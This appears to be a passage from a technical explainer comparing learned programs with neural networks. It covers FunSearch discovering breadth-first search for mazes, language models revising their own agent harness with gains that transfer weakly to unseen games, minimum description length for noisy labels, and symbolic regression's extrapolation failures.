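| Average success, tighter gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Solved all 100, training gaps | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100, tighter gaps | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

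The networks had a slightly higher average success rate on the tighter gaps. But the two state machines that had fully learned the task also solved every tighter gap, which none of the six fully successful networks did. This fits the idea that a correct program generalises, but there were only two such programs, and 28 of the 30 searches didn't find one.

### A maze that needs a queue

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that these benchmarks are too easy to reveal an advantage for programs, and propose tasks that require a data structure networks have trouble learning to use. Their example is a sparse maze, with corridors two squares wide. The robot can reach the goal in an ordinary Karel maze by following the wall on its right, but that may not work in the sparse maze, so the robot has to keep track of where it has been.

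They used FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that works with a queue:

1. Put the starting square in the queue.
2. Take the square at the front. If it is the goal, return the path that led there.
3. Otherwise, add its open neighbours to the back of the queue, skipping any already seen, and go back to step 2.

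Squares enter the queue in order of distance, so the first path to reach the goal is a shortest one. The program scored 1.00 on both 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 mazes. A recurrent network averaged 0.09 and 0.11 over 30 training runs.

The contrast is large, but it has the same weakness as the earlier comparisons. The program reads the complete map of the walls and the goal's position, and works out the whole path before the robot moves. Its search can jump from one square to a distant one, which a robot exploring by moving can't do. The network apparently got only the local view and its last action. A fairer test would give the network the map too, or restrict the program to what the robot can sense.

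The network also failed on mazes of the size it trained on, so its score on the larger maze is no evidence about extrapolation. FunSearch ran only once, with a language model that had very probably seen breadth-first search many times in pretraining. Still, the result shows that a program search can find a rule that works on maps of any size when the programming language has queues and the model proposing programs can use them.

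### Software that a model tunes for itself

The harness around a language model is also a program that controls an agent, though it leaves many decisions to the model. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) examined whether improvements to such a program carry over to new tasks. They asked language models to write a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions. Each model played five games with its harness, studied the records and revised the code, then repeated the process, all without human edits. The researchers also ran every version on 20 other games, whose results the models never saw.

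Across 27 independent runs, the two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the five games but by only 2.80 on the unseen games. The 95% interval for the gain on unseen games is −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average gain could be zero. Average scores before the revisions were nearly equal, at 26.1 on the five games and 24.5 on the unseen games, so the smaller gain wasn't simply due to the unseen games being harder. Scores on the unseen games rose in 15 runs and fell in 12.

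In one run, two revisions cut the cost of playing from $31 to $7 per game by limiting the harness's memory and making each call to the model independent, but the score on the unseen games fell from 44.0 to 22.0. In another run, changes to the memory, the observations and the limits on actions raised the score on the unseen games from 29.2 to 53.6 at about the same cost. Both differences are much larger than the standard deviation of four points across ten repeats with one unchanged harness.

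The experiment doesn't compare changing code with changing a network's weights, so it can't show whether code generalises better or worse. It does show that revisions to code can suit the tasks that prompted them much better than they suit new tasks. Harnesses that people helped to develop had reached 100% on the public games with some of the same models, so there was room for larger gains.

The models were also allowed to keep the old version, but all 54 revisions changed the code. If each run had used whichever version scored best on the five games, the average gain on the unseen games would have been 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. Five runs would have got worse instead of 12. Lehmann and Vahdati chose this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a test on new runs.

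## What happens when the data are noisy or follow no short rule?

Most of the learners that received input-output pairs discarded any program that got a single example wrong, whereas a program that controls an agent can fail in a few situations and still score well. With real measurements, discarding every program that makes an error can also discard the true rule. If each label has a 1% chance of being wrong, the true rule fits 100 examples perfectly only 37% of the time, and it fits 1,000 examples perfectly about once in 23,000 tries.

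The usual remedy is to weigh errors against length. Imagine that one person has the inputs and the labels, and another has only the inputs. The first sends the labels in a message with two parts: a program, then a list of corrections for the examples the program gets wrong. The best program is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

total length = length(program) + length(corrections, given the program).

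This is a two-part code, and choosing programs this way is called the minimum description length principle. It amounts to the Bayesian formula with a length prior, written in bits. The second part has length −log₂ P(data | program). Without noise, that probability was 0 or 1, but now a program that makes a few errors gives the data a low probability instead of zero.

### One blank answer

Suppose the add-one-and-reverse task comes with 20 examples. Nineteen inputs have at most three numbers, and one has four. Whoever filled in the outputs forgot the four-number input, so its output is an empty list.

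The six-symbol rule gets this example wrong. The 12-symbol rival, which returns nothing for lists of more than three numbers, fits all 20 examples. A learner that requires an exact fit must discard the true rule, and if it chooses the rival, it will be wrong about every longer list. The two-part code gives a different result.

| Part of the message | True rule | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 24 bits | 48 bits |
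| Number of corrections (0 to 20) | 4.4 bits | 4.4 bits |
| Which example to correct | 4.3 bits | none |
| The label recorded there | 13.4 bits | none |
| Total | 46.1 bits | 52.4 bits |

The last correction takes 13.4 bits because there are 11,111 lists of up to four numbers from 1 to 10. The description that uses the true rule is about six bits shorter, which corresponds to odds of 75 to one in its favor.

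If the data included two lists of four numbers and both had blank labels, the rival would win by about 1,400 to one. That is reasonable if blanks are rare accidents, because two out of two would then be unlikely. But if the form that collected the data cuts off long lists, the learner will wrongly treat the blanks as part of the rule. The two-part code protects against random errors but not against errors that follow a pattern.

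Random errors also make each label less informative. If one yes/no label in ten is wrong, the most a label can provide falls from one bit to

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits,

so the learner needs roughly twice as many. The search can suffer much more. Gaussian elimination found the ten-position parity rule from about 100 equations, but with one label in ten wrong, the chance that 100 equations are all correct is about one in 38,000.

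### Ordinary tables of data

In the blank-answer example, an error obscured a short rule. Often there may be no short rule. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* also tests LLM-PV on five ordinary datasets, again with 200 examples each. LLM-PV has GPT-5 propose programs and uses held-back examples to choose between them. TabPFN is a network pretrained for small tables, and a random forest averages many decision trees.

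| What the learner predicts | LLM-PV | TabPFN | Random forest | XGBoost | Evolved formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | 75.8% | 77.7% | 74.2% | 71.4% | 75.2% |
| Edible or poisonous mushroom | 72.2% | 69.9% | 70.8% | 66.1% | 64.7% |
| Diabetes, from health indicators | 71.1% | 72.1% | 72.7% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
| Pulsar or radio noise (HTRU2) | 92.3% | 93.1% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 90.6% |
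| Outcome of a chess endgame | 92.3% | 93.1% | 88.1% | 93.1% | 92.5% |

LLM-PV came first only on the mushroom dataset, and its average was within half a point of TabPFN's. The evolved formulas, which had been near chance on parity, came within about two points of LLM-PV on four of the five datasets, because partly right formulas earn partial credit on this kind of data.

The scores are similar partly because the columns don't fully determine the answer. Two people of the same age, schooling and occupation can have very different incomes. If 78 of 100 people with identical records have low incomes, no program or network can be right about more than 78 of them. Below that limit, the learner has to approximate a gradual trend, and a few thresholds written in Python do this about as well as the thresholds in a decision tree.

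The Occam bound also becomes weaker. For a program that makes some errors on its m examples, the standard version is

true error ≤ observed error + √([L ln|Σ| + ln(2L²/δ)] / 2m).

The earlier 12-symbol program needed about 1,000 examples to guarantee an error of at most 5%, provided it fitted them all. If it doesn't fit them all, it needs about 10,000 to guarantee that its true error is at most five percentage points above its observed error. More examples don't lower the error of the best short program.

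The test also removed some of GPT-5's usual advantage. To keep it from recognising the datasets, the researchers multiplied the values in each column by one random number and added another, so GPT-5 couldn't tell which column was age or use what it knows about age and income. GPT-5 might do better on a company's own data with the original values and column names.

### Pixels, sounds and symbols

No short rule about pixels determines whether a photograph shows a cat. Moving the cat slightly to the left or dimming the light changes thousands of pixel values, but the photograph still shows a cat. No particular pixel has to be dark, and people recognise cats instantly without being able to say how. The programs researchers have found that work for this task are networks with millions of weights. Recognising speech is similar, because two people saying the same word produce different pressure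 readings from start to finish.

A common solution is a neurosymbolic system, in which a neural network turns the raw input into a few symbols or measurements and a program computes the answer from them. In *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs*, Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues train the network on data labelled only with the program's final answer.

Suppose the inputs are two photographs of handwritten digits and the label is their sum, 9. The network gives a high probability that the second digit is a 5, but rates 4 and 9 about equally likely for the first. Running the addition program on both guesses gives 9 and 14, so the label shows that the first digit is a 4, although nobody labelled that image. The method, ISED, uses such trial runs to estimate how to change the network's weights, so the program can be ordinary code or a call to a language model. On tasks that call a language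 model, Solko-Breslin and colleagues report that ISED reaches accuracy comparable to that of earlier methods while using less data.

Leaving the addition to a program gives the network less to learn. A network that maps four images of digits directly to their sum has to handle 10,000 combinations, while one that only reads digits has to distinguish ten. The program adds any number of digits correctly, but the network's reading errors still accumulate as the list gets longer.

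The division can also start from measurements that someone has already extracted. Chaudhuri describes a program, learned by a system called NEAR, that detects when one laboratory mouse sniffs another. Its inputs are distances and accelerations instead of video. If the mice are close together, it reports a sniff; otherwise it does so only if their accelerations are similar. Its accuracy is 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a recurrent network, but a biologist can read its rule. These figures don't show whether it would work better than the network on other mice or in another cage.

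Astronomers have used the same arrangement to look for formulas. In *Conditional latent factorisation for equation discovery*, Bowles (2026) started with a pretrained network that summarises a galaxy's spectrum in a few numbers, then searched for an equation that predicts the mass of the galaxy's stars from those numbers. The equations had a physically sensible form, but a further test suggested that much of their predictive power came from properties linked to which galaxies were bright enough for the survey to include. Even a short formula that depends on such properties may not work for a survey with a different brightness limit.

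### Formulas outside the fitted range

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits numerical data. It is a form of program learning whose building blocks are arithmetic and functions such as sine and logarithm. Researchers can test extrapolation directly by fitting a formula on one range of inputs and checking it on another.

Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, illustrate the hope with a cooling object. By Newton's law, the temperature after time t is

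T(t) = T_room + (T_start − T_room)·e^(−kt).

A polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes of data matched them well, but then predicted that the object would cool below room temperature. The polynomial fitted to a sine wave also went wrong outside the range of its data. A formula found by PySR, a widely used evolutionary search program, extrapolated better.

PySR can fail in the same way. Fall (2026), in *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression*, gave it 50 noisy points between −2 and 2 from the curve

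y = −1.793 + 0.125x + 0.163x².

PySR returns a shortlist of formulas of different complexity and recommends one. It recommended exp(x − 2.146) − 1.808. The shortlist also included a longer formula, sin(0.167x + 0.608)·(x − 3.148).

| x | True curve | Recommended formula | Longer formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 15.5 | 1.8 |
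| 10 | 15.8 | 2,574 | 5.2 |

The recommended formula has an R² of 0.82 for x between −2 and 2, but −43 for x between 3 and 5. A negative R² is worse than always predicting the average. The longer formula has an R² of 0.98 on the first range and 0.48 on the second. Neither formula is the true rule, and both are far off by x = 10.

Fall treats the two formulas as nearly tied within the fitted range, but the recommended one has about seven times the squared error. The two-part code shows how much that matters. For random errors with standard deviation σ, minimising the total message length is the same as minimising

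average squared error + (2σ² ln 2 / N) × (formula length in bits),

where N is the number of points. With σ = 0.05 and N = 50, each extra bit has to reduce the average squared error by about 0.00007. The longer formula reduces it by 0.0088, enough to pay for 127 extra bits, and it is only a few symbols longer. In this case, a learner that knew the noise level would have rejected the recommended formula without seeing any point outside the range.

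Shortlists like this are common. The list contained both a formula with R² above 0.5 outside the range and one with R² below −10 in 22 of 100 runs on Fall's own test problems, and in 49 of 100 on SRBench, a standard benchmark. Fall's remedy is to prefer formulas whose slope and curvature match the data at the edges of the range. This raised the share of good extrapolations from 14% to 34% on Fall's problems but made no overall difference on SRBench, where the share was 60% with or without it.

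A larger comparison suggests that excess formula length does harm. In *SymbolicArena*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 15 methods on 50 problems with noise-free data, and all 15 scored lower outside the training range than inside it. The table shows the four methods with the most compact formulas and the three with the least compact. A compactness of 100 means a method's formulas were never longer than the true ones.

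| Method | Compactness | Score inside the range | Score outside | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FePySR | 89.6 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 4.4 |
| PySR | 82.6 | 70.3 | 66.3 | 4.1 |
| iMCTS | 80.4 | 77.9 | 73.4 | 4.6 |
| DSO | 79.9 | 38.6 | 34.1 | 4.4 |
| SymbolFit | 38.9 | 59.0 | 48.5 | 10.6 |
| E2ESR | 31.5 | 57.1 | 42.4 | 14.7 |
| RAG-SR | 11.3 | 48.6 | 35.5 | 13.1 |

The other eight methods lost between 6.4 and 9.8 points, so the four most compact methods had the four smallest losses and the three least compact had the three largest. The scores are logarithmic, so a loss of four points means the squared error typically grew about fourfold, and a loss of 14.7 means it grew more than a hundredfold. The methods differ in many other ways, so length may not be the whole cause. But fit inside the range doesn't explain the pattern, since DSO fitted poorly there and still lost little.

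Even good predictions outside the training range don't prove that a formula is right. Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that when x is large, slight noise hides the difference between x² and x² + log x. At x = 100, the values are 10,000 and about 10,005. Near zero the logarithm dominates, so a formula that omits it would pass a test on large inputs and fail badly on small ones. Their benchmark therefore checks whether a method recovers the true formula. On 40 physics equations with only five samples per dimension, PySR recovered 96.5%, and a method that systematically enumerates short formulas recovered all of them. So a few samples can be enough to recover a formula when the true rule is short, the variables are known and the language contains the right operations.

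Scoring methods can also hide failures. *L2G-SR* (2026) trains a guide for formula searches that use a language model. It reports that, on one oscillation problem, 91% of predictions outside the training distribution were within 1% of the true value. That figure leaves out the 500 worst of 10,000 points. Counting those as failures would lower it to about 87%.

### Equations for change

Many scientific laws describe how fast something changes. Newton's law of cooling, for example, can be written as

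dT/dt = −k(T − T_room),

which says that an object cools faster the further it is above room temperature. Noise is a particular problem here because the learner has to infer rates from differences between readings. If two readings a minute apart can each be off by half a degree, the estimated rate can be off by a full degree per minute. A hot drink may cool by three degrees a minute at first, but an hour later the true rate is far smaller than the possible error.

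Case and Danger extended their puzzle solver, AlexNot, to find differential equations from sparse and noisy series of measurements. The new version, AlexNot-ODE, rediscovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business. Because AlexNot favours compact descriptions, it can choose a simpler rule that fits the data less closely. It also keeps a weighted set of candidates, which is useful when noise leaves several equations plausible. Rediscovery is an easier test than discovery, though, because the researchers know in advance that a compact equation exists.

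Networks can also help recover equations from noisy data. Strey (2025), in *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations*, combines differential equations with learned parts and uses the measurements to correct the simulation as it runs. Without these corrections, small errors in a chaotic system grow until the simulation no longer resembles the data. The method recovered the correct form of the equations for two chaotic systems, one of them a real electrical circuit, even when the noise in one measured quantity was five times as large as the signal. But Strey warns that even when an equation fits the data perfectly, other equations may fit equally well.

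### Four questions about a new problem

A program can use its inputs directly if they are known variables, such as prices, distances or temperatures. If they are pixels or sound, a network has to extract the variables first, and its mistakes limit what any program can do with those variables.

One way to test whether a process follows a short rule is to fit programs of increasing length and measure each one's error on held-out examples. If the error drops sharply at some length and then stays near the noise level, there is probably a short rule. If it falls a little with every added condition, a tree or a network will probably predict as well with less searching.

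To estimate how noisy the labels are, two people can label the same inputs independently. If they disagree on 18% of yes/no answers, and their errors are random and equally common, each is wrong about 10% of the time, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A program that fits such labels perfectly has almost certainly learned some of the mistakes.

If no one will use the result beyond the training range, ordinary held-back examples are a fair test, and a network may be the simpler choice. Otherwise, it is better to hold back one end of the range, such as the largest fifth of the inputs, than a random fifth. When several formulas still fit the data, the most useful new measurement is one where their predictions differ. In Fall's example, the two formulas predict 4.6 and 0.8 at x = 4, but a reading there would give about 1.3. Since the noise is only 0.05, that reading would rule out both.
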